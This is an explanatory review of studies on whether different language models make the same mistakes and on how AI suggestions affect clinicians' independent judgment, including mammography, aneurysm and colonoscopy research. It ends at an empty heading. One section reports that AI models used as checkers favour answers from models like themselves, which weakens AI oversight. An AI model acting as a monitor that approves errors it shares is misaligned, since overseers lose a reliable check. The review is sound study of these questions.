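*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option more often than they would by guessing at random. The paper used data from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which Stanford University runs, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guesses. On a leaderboard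 run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options. Their wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for comparing models' mistakes, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked right, and law students might well choose it too.

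Kim and colleagues also found that on HELM, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy made a bigger difference there. Two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy matched about 14 points more often than two average ones. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 7 points and sharing a basic design added 8, while the same difference in accuracy added 5.

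Models from different companies sometimes seem to be almost the same product. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each picked one of the models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since careful human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of these applicants as unsuitable too.

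### Better models, more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a more refined measure called CAPA:

**CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would give the same answer. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions and both will make the same mistake on about 1%, so they should agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is about 0.4. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. CAPA also accounts for the models' confidence, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers count as more alike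 than two that are certain of different answers.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% right compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%. An AI checker is likely to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

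The researchers then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If that pattern continues, AI checkers will become less independent of one another as they improve.

### Spiro's forecasting study

Forecasts allow a different kind of test, because a model gives a probability instead of choosing an option. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) took 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes. Spiro defined each model's error as that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs, an average of 0.77. All three models overestimated the probability of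 a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, but the average correlation was still 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions where this seemed most likely.

Spiro contrasts this with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. That range comes from a 2014 paper by other researchers, not from the people who answered these questions, and the comparison may be unfair. Everyone who forecasts a question is scored against the same outcome, which raises the correlation between their errors. If yes and no are equally common, two people who pick probabilities completely at random will have errors with a correlation of 0.75 on this measure. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not enough by itself to show that the models reason alike. A fair test would calculate the same correlation for individual Metaculus users on the same questions.

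In a second study, Spiro tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the answers the three models later gave, but both the crowd and the models had also moved towards what happened. Once Spiro allowed for this, the crowd had closed only about 2% of the gap between its earlier forecast and the models', which could easily be chance.

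This null result is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Spiro estimates it would have needed about 500 questions to do so reliably. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters. Their combined forecasts had about half the average squared error of the best model's, so they had little reason to copy a chatbot. The second forecast also dates from early 2023, before any of the three models existed.

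The third study compared the crowd's errors with the models' across five topics. Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models tended to be too confident about the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, the crowd overestimated the chance of a yes by 25.0 percentage points and the models by 24.9. The crowd couldn't have learned this from chatbots, so Spiro suggests that the models inherited it from human writing. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28, but it would have risen if the crowd had been copying chatbots.

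However, with only five topics and only 60 questions from the later period, the change could be due to chance. The resemblance might also come partly from shared outcomes, since a run of technology questions that happened to have the answer no would make both people and models look overconfident. If Spiro is right about inheritance, a person working without AI may still share some of the models' blind spots.

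### Are the questions just hard?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that much of the apparent overlap in models' mistakes depends on the baseline. They object that neither Kim's baseline nor Goel's allows for some questions being harder than others. Their paper reanalyses data from Kim and colleagues' study, which Garg also worked on.

Two models' errors can be correlated just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model is wrong on 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each half. Each model is wrong on 50% of questions overall, so if we ignored difficulty, we would expect both to be wrong on 25%. Both are actually wrong on 41%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.64.

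Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. Most of the excess agreement in both leaderboards then disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

But the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer seemed alike, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. The resemblance reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, and they conclude that the HELM data aren't enough to determine whether the models are too alike. In the Hugging Face data, differences in difficulty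 don't explain all of the similarity among models from the same developer or family.

When AI models fail on the same case, the cause matters less for independent checking than whether a person would have failed too. Replacing a human checker with a second model loses little if the case is hard for everyone, but it removes a useful check if the case is hard only for AI models. It is therefore more useful to measure difficulty by how people perform, since a measure based on AI performance would count the models' shared blind spots as difficult cases.

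Kohli has such a measure, because 100 people labelled every item that the nine AI judges saw. On the main dataset, the judges' majority was right 72% of the time, while the majority of equally accurate independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. The models did worse on items where people disagreed more, but this difference in difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall. When the items were divided more finely by difficulty, it explained at most about a third of the shortfall on any dataset. So at least on short language puzzles, the models share errors that human disagreement doesn't predict.

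Other researchers worry that models differ too much. If two equally accurate models would make opposite decisions about the same person, the outcome depends on which one the institution happened to buy. Gorecki and Hardt tested both worries in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), using 50 models, six prediction tasks and four versions of the prompt. Even a single model's predictions varied somewhat with the wording of the prompt. Different models resembled one another, but it was rare for all of them to fail the same person. That is reassuring for someone who can apply to many lenders, but less so for a patient whose scan only two models will read.

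### Tests on models from 2026

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, but some tests cover newer ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were right only 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models had found each pair, the correlation among six leading models barely changed.

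Mistakes in the answer key might account for some of this. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the more accurate the models are, the larger the share of their apparent errors that comes from the key. Suppose two judges err independently on 5% of such pairs, and the key is wrong on 3%. Each judge will appear to be wrong about 8% of the time, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33. That is well below 0.56, but it means correlations between very accurate models need careful checking. Mistakes in the key might also explain part of the trend that Goel and colleagues found.

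In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) counted how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed on the same problem. All of them were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. A large group of models can therefore fail on the same problems even when pairs of them look fairly independent, although errors in the answer key could also produce this pattern.

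Question format also made a big difference. On a multiple-choice science test, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, perhaps because with so many models, one usually guesses correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of those questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. Most research on shared errors uses multiple-choice questions, but doctors and auditors rarely have a list of options to choose from in their work, so this research may miss many cases in which all models fail.

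*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, scored how far models' responses deviated from the desired result on 62 tasks, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's scores and Gemini's. With so few tasks, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, and the scores measured the size of deviations, not whether answers were wrong. Still, the result suggests that the overlap between two leading models depends heavily on the task. All of these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026.

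### Why models might share errors

Shared training data is the best-supported explanation for different AI models making the same mistakes. In experiments reported in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), systems trained on the same data produced more similar outcomes for the same people. Cohen and colleagues' proof about people missing from a dataset shows how this can happen. It is still a conjecture that shared data explains the errors of commercial chatbots. These chatbots probably learn from much of the same public internet, but their makers keep the details secret, so outsiders can't compare the data or retrain the models without the shared part.

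Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results when systems shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Goel and colleagues looked at Mamba, an alternative to the design that most language models use, and concluded that switching to Mamba might not be enough to make errors more varied.

Similar fine-tuning may also lead models to make the same mistakes. After a model has learned from raw text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. If companies reward the same kinds of answer, their models may become more alike. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models with this extra training, which fits the idea but doesn't prove it. Hossain and colleagues tested one common fine-tuning method on three small models, and the correlation between their errors fell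 slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That counts against the simplest version of the theory, although commercial fine-tuning is far more extensive.

Models may also share mistakes because developers often train one model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. The trained model probably learns some of the wrong answers along with the correct ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists distillation among the reasons not to treat different vendors' models as independent, but none of these studies measures how much of the overlap it causes. Distillation could explain the near-identical models from Google and Writer, but so could a licensing deal or a shared earlier model.

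### Does buying from several vendors restore independence?

Several of these studies compare pairs of models from the same vendor or family with pairs from different ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) also compares 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true.

| Study | Error correlation, same vendor or family | Error correlation, different vendors or families |
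|---|---|---|
| Kohli, language puzzles | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Changing vendor usually lowers the correlation between models' errors, but not by much. In Kohli's study, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar.

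A different model is still a much better checker than a second run of the same one. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated attempts by one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If a model misses 5% of cases, or 50 in every 1,000, and the checker has the same miss rate, these correlations imply that a second run would catch about 10 of the 50 and a different model about 28. A checker whose errors were unrelated to the first model's would catch about 48. Adding a second model therefore restores only part of the independence that an institution loses by relying on one.

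The choice of model can matter more than the choice of vendor. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families slightly increased shared errors. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, mostly because some models were much more accurate than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, reduced wrong answers by about a tenth by choosing models according to how differently they construct their responses. A buyer would learn more by testing two models on the same cases than by comparing their vendors.

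What the institution does when the models disagree also matters. A majority vote often discards useful information. On the Colombian law questions, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98% of questions. To benefit from that, someone has to notice the disagreement and work out which answer is right.

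Having a person settle every item on which the models disagree could be a lot of work. Kohli's nine AI judges were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 items, which would leave 681 for a person. The judges were also unanimously wrong on 29 of those 319, and comparing their answers would not have revealed these errors.

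## Does a person who works with AI still judge independently?

An institution that doesn't trust a second AI model to catch the first one's mistakes will usually ask a person to do it. That person generally sees the AI's answer while working, so their judgment may depend on it. Automation bias can affect them from the first day. Researchers measure it by planting wrong suggestions and counting how often people accept them. Deskilling takes longer and becomes visible only when someone has to work without the AI again.

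### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

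| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were also swayed the most by suggestions that overstated the danger. Their average score on the study's measure of bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

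The experiment compares readings made with right and wrong suggestions, but not unaided readings, so readers might have made some of the mistakes anyway. A simple model gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose a reader copies the suggestion on a share f of the images, and ignores it on the rest and is right with probability q. The reader's accuracy is then f + (1 − f)q when the suggestion is right and (1 − f)q when it is wrong, so the difference is f. Under this model, inexperienced readers copied the suggestion about 60% of the time, moderately experienced readers 57% and very experienced readers 37%. Their accuracy on the images they judged for themselves would have been 49%, 57% and 72%, respectively. The model assumes that the images with right and wrong suggestions were equally hard, and that readers either copied a suggestion or ignored it completely.

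Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures to ordinary practice. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the ratings. These differences could bias the result in either direction. A radiologist with a real patient has more reason to check an image again, but readers who see a wrong suggestion every three or four images have more reason to be suspicious than readers whose system is nearly always right.

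Experts did better in a later experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Su Hwan Kim (not the Kim who compared models' wrong answers), Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI tool and once without. On ten of the scans, the tool had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

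Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that these features were not aneurysms. When they could see the AI's marks, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. For the three moderately experienced readers, the number of certain readings fell from 18 to 14, which could be due to chance. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 readings both with and without AI.

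Three readers are too few to show that experts are immune, and the mammogram experiment suggests they aren't. The task may also explain the difference. An expert can look at a mark on a blood vessel and dismiss it, but an overall rating gives them nothing specific to check. Sánchez suggests that AI is most useful when people can check its output with little effort, though this remains a hypothesis.

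The aneurysm tool also helped readers a lot. The least experienced readers found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and 100% with it. Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, and the group as a whole was no worse at recognising healthy patients.

### When the AI misses something

Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms. Many of the readers in their study assumed the manufacturer had designed the tool to miss as few aneurysms as possible, and worried little about those it might miss. But an independent check matters most when the AI misses something, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look again.

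Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% of cancers unaided but only 39% with the prompts. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. Still, it comes closest to measuring how AI affects an independent check, because it compares the same people with and without AI on cases where the AI failed.

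People can also ignore AI when they shouldn't. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, which is no clear difference. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, so the physicians would have done much better by copying its answers. Nobody knows why they didn't, but they may have asked it the wrong questions or rejected suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

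One difference between these experiments is that the physicians had to ask GPT-4 for its opinion, while the radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. If that explains the results, showing people the AI's answer by default would harm independent judgment more than requiring them to use a chatbot a certain number of times a month.

### What makes people more or less likely to defer

The order of the two judgments probably matters. Kim and colleagues told readers to examine the AI's marks before the original scan, so their experiment shows what happens when the AI's judgment comes first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, cited in Hatmi's *The Flattening*, 2026) found in an experiment that "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before accepting AI advice, can reduce overreliance. Asking readers to record a judgment first helps only if the institution keeps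 that judgment and acts on it when it differs from the AI's. If readers can quietly change their judgment after seeing the AI's answer, automation bias can still determine what happens to the patient.

Time pressure probably makes people defer to AI more, but neither radiology experiment tested this. Kim and colleagues suspect their readers were more thorough than usual because they knew they were looking for aneurysms and didn't have a normal workload. The effect in practice may depend on how a hospital uses the 43 seconds the AI saved on each scan. It could let radiologists spend that time looking more closely, or it could give them more scans to read.

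A duty to justify disagreement can change what people do even if it doesn't change what they think. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to defend a contrary opinion. These radiologists still judge independently, but their decisions no longer reflect that judgment. If an institution demands reasons only for disagreement, it makes agreement the easier choice. Sánchez reports a proposal by the ethicist Daniel Sokol that clinicians should be able to justify accepting an AI recommendation as well as rejecting it, which would remove this imbalance.

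Training doesn't fully protect people's judgment from faulty AI advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers gave half of them AI advice with serious errors in three of six cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The course may still have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

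Some of this deference is not specific to AI. The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. But a mistaken model can mislead physicians at every hospital that uses it, rather than in a single department as a consultant would.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools help by marking possible growths on the screen.

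Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the tool was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for other specialists, describes this as the first study of how AI exposure affects colonoscopies done without it.

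A fall of six percentage points means that doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 points. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before the tool was introduced and eight after, so there is no sign that they missed the most dangerous growths more often.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed in the same months. The patients differed slightly, with more men in the later group, but men are more likely to have adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detection were still 31% lower. A change in how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera is harder to rule out, because the researchers didn't report it. Doctors tend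 to find more adenomas when they withdraw the camera slowly. Zhou also notes that it isn't clear whether all the patients examined without AI in the later period were randomly assigned to that group.

The study also had no comparison centres without AI, where detection might have fallen too. Some drift is normal. In a later American study, detection fell by 0.7 points at sites that had received no AI. That is much less than the six-point fall in the earlier study, but the American sites performed more than 150 times as many colonoscopies, so chance affected their figures far less.

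Even if AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something and stopped searching as actively. Zhou mentions another experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. That habit might reverse within weeks of switching the AI off, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The Polish study didn't follow the doctors long enough to tell which had happened.

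### Evidence against deskilling

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in detection over three years at a hospital in Yokohama. The hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked each group of doctors with a running total that rises when detection is better than expected and falls when it is worse. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve, even without AI, while the weaker ones showed no significant change without it.

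Doctors at the Japanese hospital worked both with and without AI throughout, which may have preserved their skills. But the Polish centres also continued to do some colonoscopies without AI, so working both ways doesn't explain why the results differ. The dip in the Polish study may have been temporary, or the difference may come from the patients, the doctors or chance. Neither study tested doctors who always use AI, as they would under a strict mandate.

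In February 2026 the journal Endoscopy published an exchange of letters about the Japanese results. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors had found more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the patients examined without AI. They suggested that AI might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This effect would occur while doctors were using AI, and their unaided skill could remain intact.

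In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answered that AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors found the cancers, which averaged about two centimetres across. The team argued that the two groups of patients had probably differed in some unmeasured way. It also accepted that existing studies vary too much to settle whether AI causes deskilling, and cited a study by Orzeszko and colleagues in which trainees who started with AI performed better in later colonoscopies.

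The gap looks smaller in the reply's raw counts than in its percentages. Doctors found 72 high-grade adenomas, the kind closest to becoming cancer, in the AI group and 79 in the other, but the reported rates were 3.0% and 4.6%. Those rates don't fit two groups of 2,356 patients, so the researchers may have divided by the number of growths found instead. Since AI finds more small growths, it would lower that percentage even if doctors missed nothing dangerous. The counts for invasive cancer were 16 and 31, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

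A much larger American study found a clear benefit while the AI was available. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compares 42 randomly chosen Veterans Health Administration facilities that received AI devices with 97 that didn't. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, doctors improved whatever their starting level, and the rate of cancers found did not differ significantly. That counts against Henry and East's suggestion, although the study had no data on the size of growths.

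The American study didn't measure how well these doctors would do without AI, and Dominitz and colleagues say that the risk of deskilling "remains undetermined". That risk may soon be harder to study at the Veterans Health Administration, which used the results in deciding to buy the devices for all its facilities. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* raises a particular concern about trainees, whose lack of skill AI could hide until they have to work without it.

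### Performance after a few minutes with AI

Randomised experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, though so far they have mostly covered short periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. Some worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the others worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve without help. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

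| Experiment | Solved without AI: never had it | Solved without AI: had just used it | Skipped: never had it | Skipped: had just used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, improved design | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but in the AI group even people who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems was also small enough in that experiment to be chance.

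How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. But people chose how to use it, and those who mainly asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

People who copied answers from the chatbot probably missed the practice that the others got, or found it tedious to work unaided after getting instant answers, since ten or fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't erase someone's knowledge of fractions. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the effect might disappear within an hour. But even a brief loss of effort could matter for a reviewer who switches between AI-assisted and unaided work during the day.

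### Why an employer might accept the loss of skill

Economists have used models to work out what could happen over a whole career if relying on AI does slow learning. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, assume that skill grows when people do the work themselves and fades when they hand it to AI. In the long run it settles at:

**skill = full potential × (1 − share of work given to AI)**

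Someone who gives half their work to AI therefore ends up with half the skill they could have had. The employer or worker who decides how much AI to use knows this but values current output more than future output.

Suppose an expert produces 1 unit of work unaided, and the AI tool helps experts and novices equally. With values like those in one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a decision-maker who discounts future output by 10% a year gives one-eighth of the work to AI. Output first rises to 1.11, but as the expert's skill fades it settles at 0.98, slightly less than the expert produced unaided. A more impatient decision-maker, who discounts future output by 30% a year, gives a quarter of the work to AI, and output rises to 1.19 before settling at 0.94.

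A mandate can make this worse by giving the decision to someone more impatient. Workers have a reason to protect a skill they will need for decades, while a manager may care mostly about this quarter's results. If the tool is powerful enough, output stays higher in the long run even though skill declines. An employer could then be right to require AI for the sake of productivity and still end up with nobody able to check the AI's work.

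Cai (2026) adds in *The AI Skill Trap* that AI learns from what workers do. People who work unaided produce new information, while those who copy the AI mostly repeat what it already contains. Individual workers have no incentive to avoid giving the AI poorer data, so they use it more than is good for everyone. In Cai's simulations, workers divide into skilled experts and people who depend entirely on AI. If all newcomers start with little skill, most end up in the dependent group. A planner who took the effect on data into account would cut the average share of work done with AI from 88% to 39%, but some workers would still depend on it completely.

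In this model, making the AI 20 times better at learning from data doesn't solve the problem, because the data contain too little new information. Cai expects the argument to be weaker where anyone can verify an answer, as in formal mathematics, and stronger where people find out slowly, and without certainty, whether they were right, as in clinical or legal judgment. Both models assume that heavy AI use slows learning, so they can't be evidence that it does. Cai cites the Polish colonoscopy study to support this assumption, but the study is too weak to establish how large or lasting the effect is.

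### Do people who use AI start to think alike?

If AI users come up with the same ideas, they may also make the same mistakes. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people with AI produced more creative work than people without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. This means that the average person with AI did better than about 61% of people without it. But the ideas of people with AI were less varied, by 0.86 standard deviations.

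Hatmi's essay, an entry for a Cambridge risk-management prize, attributes these figures for creativity and variety to an analysis of 379 experimental conditions. That analysis, by Holzner and colleagues, in fact covers 127 results from 28 studies, and most of those results compare people against AI working alone. The gain in creativity comes from 21 results, and the loss of variety from only six, in four studies. One of the six is unusually large, and without it the loss shrinks from 0.86 to 0.66.

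A more recent analysis with more data on variety, De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a smaller effect. A conference paper with the same number of studies and results, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), puts the loss of variety at 0.33. The effect was stronger when the task left less room for different ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas may remain more alike after they stop using AI.

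People who use AI can converge on exactly the same words. Hatmi describes an experiment by Meincke and colleagues in which nine people who asked ChatGPT to help them invent a toy all named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The convergence can also be hard to see. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, which draws on 372,793 essays from four American universities, proposes that AI can make people's vocabulary more varied while their ideas become more alike.

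At least one experiment found the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people example ideas before asking for their own. Groups who saw many examples from ChatGPT came up with more varied ideas than groups who saw only other people's, although the individual ideas were no more creative. Holzner and colleagues include this experiment in their comparison of people with AI, but not in their figure for variety. The participants saw a selection of AI ideas and then worked alone, which may have broadened their thinking in a way that asking a chatbot for an answer doesn't.

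Variety in toy names is also different from independence in checking. When a question has a right answer, people agree more often as they get better at answering it, which is good. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that in Riedl and Bogert's study of 52,000 online chess players, those who used AI feedback played better but chose more similar openings. To show that AI makes people worse at catching one another's mistakes, researchers would have to compare people's errors, as the radiology experiments do. The forecasters in Spiro's study showed little sign of moving towards the models' answers, though the study was too small to rule this out.

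### How much of the check remains

The mammogram experiment can give a rough estimate of how much a checker's contribution shrinks. In the earlier example, a human reader misses 10% of the cases that need attention, and an AI tool independently misses 5%, or 50 in every 1,000. The estimate assumes that the human copies the AI's answer as often as the radiologists in the simple model did, and otherwise judges as well as before.

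| Reader | Copies the AI's answer | AI's misses that the reader catches | Both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't seen the AI's answer | 0% | 45 | 5 |
| Very experienced | 37% | 28 | 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 20 | 30 |
| Inexperienced | 60% | 18 | 32 |

A reader who sees the AI's answer therefore keeps between about 40% and 63% of their value as an independent check. The eye-tracking experiment gives a similar figure of about 55%, since readers found 71% of the AI's missed cancers unaided and 39% with AI. Both estimates come from small experiments with unusually many AI errors, so the evidence doesn't support a figure much more precise than "roughly half".

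Even the inexperienced reader and the AI together miss only 32 cases if someone follows up every case either of them flags, compared with 50 for the AI alone and 100 for the reader alone. So a hospital with only one unaided reader would still gain by adding AI, but a hospital that already has a separate human check would lose some of that check's value by showing the person the AI's answer first.

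Deskilling would weaken the check further. If unaided detection fell by a fifth, as it did in Poland, the very experienced reader would catch about 22 of the AI's misses instead of 28. That part of the estimate is much less certain because the Japanese study found no such fall.

An institution could measure the loss of independent judgment among its staff by giving them cases the AI is known to have got wrong and showing its answer on half of them. Their overall accuracy won't reveal the problem, because staff who simply agree with the AI will usually be right. Sánchez also proposes recording how often clinicians override the AI and occasionally testing their unaided skill. The override rate is hard to interpret without that test, because a reviewer who almost never disagrees may have an excellent tool or may have stopped checking.

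## What happens to second opinions in medicine when AI becomes standard?

Formal rules requiring clinicians to use AI seem rare. They are more likely to encounter AI as a default, in an alert or summary that appears in a patient's record, and some clinicians have legal reasons not to disagree with it. The effect on second opinions is easiest to study in breast screening, where many programmes already have two people read every scan.

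### What clinicians have to do

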